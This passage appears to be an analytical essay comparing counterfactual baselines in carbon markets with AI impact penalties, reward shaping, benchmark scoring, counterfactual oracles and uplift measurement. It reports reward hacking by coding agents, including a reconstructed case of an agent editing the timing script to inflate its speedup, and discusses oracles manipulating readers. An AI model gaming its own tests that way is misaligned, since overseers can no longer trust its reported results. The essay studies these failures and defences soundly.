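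Φ((*r*′ − *r*) ÷ σ), where σ² = *v* + *v*′ − 2ρ√(*vv*′)

Here *r* and *r*′ are the average outcomes of the two actions, *v* and *v*′ are their variances, and Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's outcome under one action and the same person's outcome under the other. Nobody experiences both outcomes, so we cannot determine ρ from any data.

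The correlation makes a large difference. If a treatment improves the average outcome by one standard deviation, it harms 24% of patients when ρ is 0, 16% when ρ is 0.5 and 1.3% when ρ is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values, which reflects the uncertainty, but the agent has to act on one penalty, so someone has to choose one value of ρ.

### Newer uses of baselines

The older designs are still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the attainable utility idea to language-model agents, penalising actions that overseers score differently from a designated cautious action.

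Another approach needs no general baseline. *RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks and penalizes them for breaking listed rules, such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Nearly all episodes became free of violations, and the agents still completed their tasks at a high rate. A log of the agent's actions shows whether it broke a rule, so nobody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The requirement to destroy HFC-23 has the same advantage over credits for destroying it. But the rules protect only what someone thought to list, the limitation that impact penalties were meant to overcome.

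*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline to judge an agent rather than to constrain it. The baseline, *V*₀, is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful, but knocking over one vase is not a catastrophe, so the definition needs a second reference point.

They call it the orthogonal value, *V*⊥, which is the value of a world that has nothing to do with what people want. In the building game Minecraft, it could be the value of filling every cell with a random block. The result would almost never contain a usable building, but it would also be far better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia might be a city of giant spiders. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

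*V* ≤ *V*₀ − η(*V*₀ − *V*⊥)

At η = 1, the agent has wiped out everything that made the baseline better than a world unrelated to human wishes.

In the gridworld example, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of that, 4.1 comes from the good state people had already created and 3.7 from improvements they would make later. An evaluator who used the starting state as the baseline would set the threshold for harm at 4.1. An agent that delivered a value of 6 would then look beneficial, although people would have been better off without it. The correct baseline requires a forecast of human progress without the agent, which would be much harder to make for the real world than for a grid.

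### How the errors differ from those in carbon offsets

A fixed error in a carbon baseline doesn't necessarily change what a landowner does, because it adds the same number of credits to every option. An impact penalty depends on the distance between the outcome and the baseline, so even a fixed error can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose a tank would hold 60 litres of water without the agent, but the agent's model predicts 40, and the penalty is 1 point for each litre of difference. The agent can avoid a 20-point penalty by draining 20 litres, even though nobody asked it to.

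The incentive to influence the baseline also differs. A carbon developer and an agent rewarded for improvement both gain from a large gap between the baseline and what actually happens, while an agent with an impact penalty gains from a small one. It can close the gap by causing fewer side effects, which is the purpose of the penalty, or by making the baseline resemble what it plans to do. The stepwise baseline allows some of this second approach because it includes the agent's past actions. Once an agent has opened the door, the broken vase can become part of its baseline, much as waste-gas plants could raise their baselines through their own production.

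Naiff and Goel point out that, outside a simulator, an agent has to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it using its own imperfect model of the world. They argue, without an experiment, that the agent could therefore also reduce its penalty by changing the model so that its actions appear to have little effect. This might barely harm its performance at its task if the errors were confined to what would happen if it did nothing. An agent that usually acts rarely finds out whether such predictions are right.

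Selection also takes a different form. Landowners join a programme when its baseline favours them. An agent can't opt out of its penalty, but it does choose among plans, and it will tend to choose those whose side effects its model underestimates. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it happens even if the agent has no intention to deceive. If 30 plans would each incur a penalty of 30 points, and the agent's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest predicted penalty will appear to be only about 10.

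The designers still choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the penalty's weight. In the gridworlds, they could check those choices against a known right answer. If a company's agent kept failing at useful tasks, the company could lower the weight or pick a more lenient baseline, and an outsider would have no known right answer to check those changes against.

Decision markets can keep forecasters honest by making some choices at random, and designers could use a similar method to partially check an agent's predictions about inaction. They could make the agent do nothing at a few random moments and compare the results with its predictions. This would expose a model that was wrong on average about inaction, but it would not show what would have happened on the occasions when the agent acted. It would also be too dangerous for an agent driving a car.

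## Rewards for improvement and agents that alter the comparison

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward for moving the world away from a baseline. Developers also reward agents for improving on a baseline, for example by scoring a new program on how much faster it runs than the old one. Like a carbon credit, such a reward is safe only if the agent receiving it can't change the baseline.

### Baselines that cancel out

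Developers use a harmless kind of baseline all the time. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent picks each action *a* with some probability π(*a*). The algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal settings to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward *R*(*a*) that followed. The average adjustment is

Σ π(*a*) × *R*(*a*) × ∇log π(*a*)

where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each setting. Most developers subtract a baseline *b*, such as the agent's recent average reward, and use *R*(*a*) − *b* instead. If *b* is the same for every action, the average adjustment stays the same. Because π(*a*) × ∇log π(*a*) equals ∇π(*a*), the part they subtract is

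*b* × Σ ∇π(*a*) = *b* × ∇Σ π(*a*) = *b* × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero, and multiplying those changes by a constant makes no difference.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make learning less noisy. Suppose an agent chooses between action A, worth 12 points, and action B, worth 10, and its only setting is the probability of choosing A, currently one half. Without a baseline, trying A produces an adjustment of +24 and trying B produces −20. The average is +2, in favour of A, but the agent learns little from a single attempt. With a baseline of 11, either attempt produces +2. A baseline of 1,000 gives −1,976 and +1,980, which are useless individually but still average +2.

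An inaccurate baseline can slow the agent's learning, but on average it doesn't push the agent towards the wrong action. A fixed carbon baseline similarly cancels out when a landowner compares options. The agent can't leave the scheme, so there is no selection bias.

The proof fails if the baseline depends on the action. Suppose choosing B also lowers the baseline from 11 to 5. B now scores 5 and A scores 1, so the average adjustment is −4 and training favours the worse action.

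Training algorithms often let the baseline vary with the agent's situation, because some situations are worth more than others. This is harmless because the algorithm uses the baseline only to compare the actions available in that situation. But if a designer subtracts the baseline from the reward itself at every step, the agent can gain by moving into situations with low baselines. Similarly, a salesperson with a bonus for beating last year's figures gains from a bad year because it lowers the next year's target.

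### Paying for progress

An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may never reach it by trial and error, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016) recounts the case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a paper that explains how to prevent this behaviour.

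That paper, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), has the same title. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which could measure how close the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, the value of a point earned one step later compared with a point earned now. Over *n* steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out, and the discounted payments add up to

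γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the task never ends, the first term approaches zero. If it does end, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which is a constant, like *b* in the earlier proof, because the agent can't change where it started. Ng and colleagues showed that these payments never change which behaviour is best, and that other kinds of added payment can make worse behaviour optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

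The formula has to include the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer rewards the plain difference Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). An agent that gains 10 points of potential and gives them up one step later receives 10 points and then loses 10, but the later loss is discounted to 9, so each loop earns it a point. With the correct formula, γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), the agent receives 9 points and then loses 10, which is again discounted to 9, so the loop earns nothing.

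A cleaning robot shows what happens when a designer rewards gains but does not penalize losses. The floor has 100 grams of dirt on it, and the robot earns a point for each gram it removes. It can also empty its bag back onto the floor. The figures in the table are undiscounted.

| Robot's action | Dirt on the floor afterwards | Total score if only removal counts | Total score if spills cost points |
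|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 0 g | 100 | 100 |
| Empties its bag | 100 g | 100 | 0 |
| Cleans the floor | 0 g | 200 | 100 |
| Empties its bag | 100 g | 200 | 0 |
| Cleans the floor | 0 g | 300 | 100 |

The HFC-23 plants had the first kind of reward, because they earned credits for destroying the gas and paid nothing for making it. Suppose the scheme had charged a plant 11,700 credits for each tonne it made and awarded 11,700 for each tonne it destroyed. Making and destroying an extra tonne would then have earned nothing, and the plant would in effect have paid a tax on the gas it released. To persuade plants to join, the scheme could have added a fixed grant of credits. The grant would not have encouraged anyone to make more gas, but regulators would still have needed to estimate the baseline to avoid setting the grant too high.

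Deducting points for losses also requires measuring those losses correctly. If the robot pushes dirt under a rug, where its sensor can't detect it, the measured potential rises and the robot earns points even though the floor is no cleaner.

### Coding agents that change the benchmark

Coding agents that optimize software have similar opportunities when developers score them by

speedup = running time of the reference program ÷ running time of the new program

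The reference program's running time is the baseline. An agent can raise the score by making its own program faster, by making it look faster or by making the reference look slower.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks in which the agent could access some of the grading files. In one example, which Thaman reconstructed from patterns that recurred across runs, the agent alters the baseline. The agent is asked to make a matrix-multiplication program four times faster. It edits the benchmark script, cutting the number of timing runs from 10 to 2 and adding 50 milliseconds to the reference program's time, but makes only a superficial change to the program itself. The script reports a 5.1-fold speedup, and Thaman attributes 4.7 of this to the changes in the benchmark. If the two effects multiply, the program became about 1.09 times as fast.

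The added 50 milliseconds could account for nearly all of that. Suppose the reference takes 13.5 milliseconds and the new program takes 12.5, a real speedup of 1.08. Adding 50 milliseconds to the reference time raises the measured speedup to 63.5 ÷ 12.5, or about 5.1. In the reconstructed reasoning, the agent describes editing the benchmark as "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

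Thaman found the highest rates of reward hacking on performance tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning, hacked the reward in 15.8% of these tasks. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but then learned mostly from examples, did so in 0.7%. This fits the idea that heavy training on scores teaches models to exploit them, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. All 13 models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

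In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), agents write GPU kernels, the small programs that do most of an AI model's arithmetic on graphics chips. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on numerical code for high-performance computing. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents have two hours to speed up a server that runs a language model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored kernels in isolation and then put them into programs that train neural networks, to measure how much of the speedup remained.

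| Study | Rate of suspected or measured hacking | Examples of how agents raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model | skipping required steps, reading leaked answers, editing the grading code |
| *SOL-ExecBench* | 14.5% of submissions | less precise arithmetic (6.4%), altered timing functions (3.3%), work hidden from the timer (2.5%), stored answers (1.6%) |
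| *InferenceBench* | 6.1% of 180 runs | distorting the speed measurement, as with a server that reported 118 million tokens per second |
| *HPCAgent-Bench* | 0.5% of 10,633 submissions, flagged for inspection | using a graphics chip in a test meant for ordinary processors |
| Srikanth and colleagues | 32% to 55% of 38 test cases, depending on the agent | speedups that did not carry over to real training |

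These rates are not comparable, because a flagged submission may turn out to be legitimate, and Srikanth and colleagues counted speedups that disappeared in real use, whether or not the agent had exploited a flaw in the test.

Most of the hacks in the table also leave the baseline unchanged and make the new program look faster than it is, like a forest developer who under-reports clearing inside the project. About a fifth of the exploits in Thaman's study counted as tampering, but that category includes any change to the grading code or its settings. The evidence shows that agents exploit speed tests, but not how often they do so by altering the baseline.

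### Measuring the baseline again

Evaluators can correct an altered baseline by rerunning the original reference program on a machine the agent can't reach. Forest programmes have no equivalent, because nobody can rerun the past ten years without the project. In Thaman's performance tasks, only the grader's own timings count, so an agent gains nothing by editing the benchmark script.

The reference and the new program may still affect each other if they run in the same environment. A submission could change a shared setting in a way that slows both programs, or reuse the reference's output instead of computing its own. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) guards against such reuse and disqualifies submissions that contain prohibited kinds of code. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the submitted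 kernel can't modify. *CANN Bench* (2026) and *SOL-ExecBench* compare kernels with the theoretical limits of the hardware, which an agent can't change.

Evaluators can also change the inputs between runs, which exposes programs that reuse stored answers. When *HPCAgent-Bench* deliberately used fixed inputs, one program appeared to be 5,309 times faster than the reference because it had saved an earlier result, but it was 20 times faster on new inputs.

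Such defences cut the average rate of exploits in Thaman's experiment from 6.5% to 0.8%. They included moving the grader out of the agent's environment, hiding unnecessary files and verifying intermediate steps. The agents completed about as many tasks as before (82.8% compared with 83.2%). But harder tasks led to more exploits, even in models that had avoided them on the standard versions. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%, although neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

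A measurable baseline also shows when work has made no difference. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a model that called the existing routine instead of writing a new one. Its output would be correct, but its speedup over that routine would be about 1, so a score based on improvement would give it almost nothing. In a carbon market, a wind farm that would have been built anyway could earn full credits, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

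Rerunning the reference removes the agent's influence over the baseline, but someone still has to choose a sensible reference. The best agent in *InferenceBench* made its server 8.08 times as fast as a basic setup using PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. vLLM, a widely used inference program, was already 4.05 times as fast as the basic setup with its default settings, and a simple automated search over those settings made it 11.53 times as fast in the same two hours. The agent was therefore about twice as fast as the default and 30% slower than the search. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the comparison shows how much a claimed improvement depends on what the user would otherwise have done.

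### An oracle that learns from unread answers

Repeating the comparison doesn't work when an AI's answer changes the outcome it predicts. If investors read a forecast of a company's profits and act on it, nobody can observe what the profits would have been without the forecast. Rewarding an AI for accuracy might then lead it to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove that incentive from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They are particularly concerned about an oracle so capable that it could manipulate its readers into releasing it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

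1. The oracle gives an answer *o* about a measurable quantity *F*, such as next year's profit.
2. With some small probability, the system erases the answer before anyone reads it.
3. If it erases the answer, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If it doesn't, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.

The reward is

*I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

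where *I* is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest average score by reporting its true expectation. One example is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the average value of *F* when nobody reads its answer. Nobody reacts to an unread answer, so *F* doesn't depend on *o* in the cases that count, and manipulating readers earns nothing.

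The researchers tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, an oracle rewarded for accuracy on forecasts that people read could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle should predict 6, and if people read that forecast, the actual profit is 7.8.

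As intended, the network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts but not when people did. The test shows the reward works in a simple case, but the network could not manipulate anyone.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can still be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want to act on the warning so that it doesn't come true.

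### What real erasures cost

The erased episodes provide a real comparison, as the losing applicants do in a lottery for forest payments. But the oracle learns only from those episodes. If the system erases one answer in 100, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but withhold more answers from the people who asked for them.

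People can't avoid this by asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might predict that they will, and would then predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer.

The automated system also has to be able to check the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure, without having read the answer. A forecast for the next century would take too long to score, and people could die if a warning of an imminent attack were ignored. The method also doesn't extend easily to agents that act in the world, because a robot's actions can't be erased the way an unread answer can.

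Advice is also difficult to score because, if people fund a research project that an oracle recommends, its success doesn't show whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a comparison for a different design, in which the oracle can choose only from a short list of safe answers. People would also fund a random project from the list and reward the oracle for how much better the recommended project does. This is close to the harmless baseline in policy-gradient training as long as the recommended project can't affect the random one. If the recommended project could hire away the random project's staff, the oracle could earn a higher reward by recommending it even if it wasn't the best choice.

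Another problem is that a trained model may learn to pursue something other than its reward. In a forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai warns that training may not produce a model that optimizes only the score of its current answer. A model that also pursued high scores in later episodes might manipulate its readers to make future questions easier.

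Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose replacing real erasures with hypothetical ones by asking a predictive AI what would happen if its output were deleted immediately. People could then read every answer, but they would no longer have erased episodes to check the answers against. Bengio and colleagues also warn that if the hypothetical situation contradicts the AI's training data, its training objective no longer determines a single correct probability, and the AI could give any answer without penalty.

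## Measuring the difference an AI model makes

AI companies decide whether a model is safe to release partly by estimating what people could do with it that they couldn't do without it. Researchers call this difference uplift:

uplift = what people achieve with the model − what they would achieve without it

Nobody can watch the same person attempt a task for the first time both with and without a model. But researchers can give the model to people chosen at random and compare their results with those of a control group, just as they can measure the effect of forest payments by choosing which landowners get them by lottery. They still have to decide what the control group may use. Suppose that 5 of every 100 novices succeed at some dangerous task with books and ordinary web pages, 13 succeed with the best AI models already available, and 17 succeed with a new model. Compared with no AI, the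 new model's uplift is 12 successes per 100. Compared with the best available models, it is only 4 per 100, and those 4 are the source of the new model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of other available models and tools.

Both figures are correct, so a company can choose the one it prefers and an auditor would find no error. A carbon developer always gains from a larger claimed effect, but an AI company wants a large effect when it advertises a model and a small one when it assesses the model's danger. Giving the comparison group better tools makes the effect smaller.

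### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Some of the most careful measurements of uplift come from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, which also evaluates Anthropic's models. The researchers recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers had defined the tasks in advance, so splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code couldn't make AI look productive.

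The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although almost everyone had expected them to take less time. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
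|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers' second estimate is the most surprising, because they had just spent months working under both conditions. They knew how long each task had taken but had to guess how long it would have taken under the other condition, and on average they got the direction of the difference wrong.

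The slowdown may not apply to other kinds of programming. These developers knew their projects well, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and fewer than half of the developers had used the study's main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed. They do not conclude that early-2025 AI tools were useless elsewhere.

### When developers would not work without AI

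In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Despite having data on more than 800 tasks, METR considers these results unreliable estimates of the real effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

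Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Their reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A developer who submits a task has a 50% chance of having to do it by hand. If AI would save *t* hours on the task, the developer expects to lose half of that, and will submit it only if

benefit of taking part > ½ × *t*

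The tasks on which AI would save the most time are therefore the most likely to be missing. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, because including one would mean an expected loss of 9 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand. With AI, five would take 54 minutes and five would take 30, so the average would be 42 minutes, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up most from the trial, the remaining six would average 50 minutes with AI, and the measured saving would be only 17%.

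The coin flip still works for the six tasks the developer submits, so the 17% is accurate for those tasks but too low for the developer's work as a whole. Adverse selection lowers the estimate in METR's trial because the people and tasks with the largest true effects stay out. In carbon markets, it raises the estimate because the sites most likely to join are those whose baselines overstate what they achieve.

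Other problems may have lowered the estimate further. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, working without AI would look quicker than it is. METR believes its estimate is probably a lower bound on the effect for these developers, but it is unclear whether some of the errors raised or lowered it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and some wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other.

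### What workers report about themselves

Surveys don't require taking AI away from anyone, and they produce much larger estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, how much AI had helped them. The median worker reported completing tasks three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the same people gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

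The gap between AI's effect on speed and its effect on value comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose a researcher spends six hours on an important analysis that would have taken eight without AI, then two hours on a data dashboard that would have taken 16. Together, the tasks would have taken 24 hours without AI instead of eight, so AI has tripled her speed. But that comparison uses the wrong counterfactual, because without AI she would have done the analysis and never built the dashboard. If the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as the analysis, AI has raised the value of her day by only 10%.

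Output counts have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers achieve, in a note summarised in METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes. That is a large effect, but Kwa does not infer an eightfold increase in progress from the eightfold increase in code.

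Some respondents also appear to have exaggerated. METR examined the seven who reported the largest gains in value, tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could view public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may be unusual. METR still knows of only one study, its own first trial, that checked developers' estimates against measured times.

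### Comparing new models with older ones

None of these figures describes the models of late 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had found that the length of tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling every four months. METR's November 2026 update, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The post's full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

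The work that is easiest to score may not be typical. Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Measuring uplift only on tasks that a computer can check would leave out the work where AI currently helps least.

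METR has also tried a trial design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, participants couldn't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. But the study compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It was also a pilot study of a single task.

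Researchers can't run a randomised trial on a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Its main result, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

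Here the baseline is the company's own past rate of progress, and the counterfactual is what its current rate would be without AI. The two would differ if Anthropic had also gained staff or computing power. If those gains alone would have raised the rate to 1.3 times its earlier level, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.5 times (2 ÷ 1.3), still most of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't easily check the split, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. The split matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the company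 appears to have crossed it already.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested more directly whether AI helps people do dangerous things, which productivity trials don't show. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet.

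Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial is weak evidence on whether AI helped with the whole sequence. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

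The trial had so few successes because its designers had overestimated the baseline. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12%. With the actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An assessment that used the panel's forecast instead of a control group would have set the baseline at nearly twice the actual rate. If 12% of novices then succeeded with a model's help, the model would appear to make no difference, although it had nearly doubled the success rate.

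Hong and colleagues also gave the control group an internet unlike the one most people use, by blocking chatbots and the AI-written summaries that search engines now show above their results. The METR developers, by contrast, could still use ordinary search engines when the coin flip ruled out AI, even though some of those engines use AI. Blocking all AI is right for estimating how much AI in general has changed what novices can do. But to estimate what one more model would add, researchers should give the control group the search summaries and chatbots that are already available.

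The AI group's tools were also unusual, because the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured what AI could contribute if those safeguards failed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

### How three small steps add up

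AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI used a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons, asking whether a model would give novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. But the framework also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would have to remain stronger than the rival's.

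Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception in its 2025 versions. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording in late 2026 may differ.

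Such exceptions are a problem because the point of comparison changes each time someone releases a model. In the example at the start of this section, 5 novices in 100 succeeded without AI and 17 with the newest model. Suppose that increase came from three companies releasing models one after another, and each company accepted an increase of up to 5 successes per 100.

| Release | Successes per 100 before | Successes per 100 after | Increase over available models | Increase over no AI |
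|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Company B | 9 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| Company C | 13 | 17 | 4 | 12 |

Every release passes the test, yet together the releases more than triple the number of successes. Expressed as ratios, the steps appear to shrink, from 1.8 to 1.4 to 1.3. If the companies had compared each release with the fixed no-AI baseline, only the first would have passed.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because each adjustment can be small compared with the risk rivals have already created. The requirement to stay safer than the rival is a stronger limit, if someone can verify it. If one company made all three releases, it would have raised its own baseline, much as the HFC-23 plants did. It could do this unintentionally, since an ordinary commercial release has the same effect.

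### When withholding a model changes little

Marginal risk is still the right measure when a company wants to know what its own decision will change, because that depends on what people would use instead. Suppose 12 novices in 100 would succeed with company C's model, but anyone can already download a model with which 13 would succeed. Against the fixed comparison, C's model adds 7 successes and fails the test. But withholding it would protect almost nobody, because people who wanted to misuse it could use the other model, and it would deprive everyone with a legitimate use for it.

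That argument depends on the alternative being a real equivalent. A model with the same score on a biology test may refuse dangerous requests more reliably, cost more or be harder to use. It also matters whether the alternative will remain available. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards later. If C has released an unprotected model by then, those safeguards will achieve much less.

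The argument is weaker still when the alternative isn't available yet. Suppose two companies have each finished a model that would raise successes from 5 to 9, and each expects the other to release. Each can say its own release adds nothing, so both release, and neither counts the 4 extra successes. Those successes wouldn't have happened if both companies had held back. A regulator or an agreement between the companies could prevent them, so the total increase matters even when no single company can do much about it.

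AI's total effect is also becoming harder to measure. Measuring it requires a control group that works without AI, and METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to do that. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who have lost the habit of working without AI may also do it worse than they would have in 2021, which would make AI's uplift look larger. Trials that compare a new model with an old one are easier to run, but they measure only the new model's improvement over the old one.

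Researchers could estimate the total speed-up by multiplying the speed-ups from each trial, as long as they tested comparable people on the same task each time. Three successive speed-ups of 1.8 times would make people 5.8 times as fast. The errors would multiply too, so if each trial overstated the speed-up by 10%, the total would be about 33% too high.

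## How much credit AI safety work can claim

Companies, researchers and funders also make claims about how much safer their work makes AI. Such a claim compares what happens with the work to what would have happened without it. When the work changes a single model, researchers can test the model before and after. Nobody can rerun the history of a research field, a company's strategy or a law. For instance, a law that requires AI companies to publish their safety policies may change nothing at a company that already publishes one, unless the company did so because it expected the law.

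### Testing one model before and after

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how the comparison works for a model. They had AI agents try to train ten faults out of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator, which calculated

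share of gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained score)

If a model answers honestly in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%. The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark did not improve.

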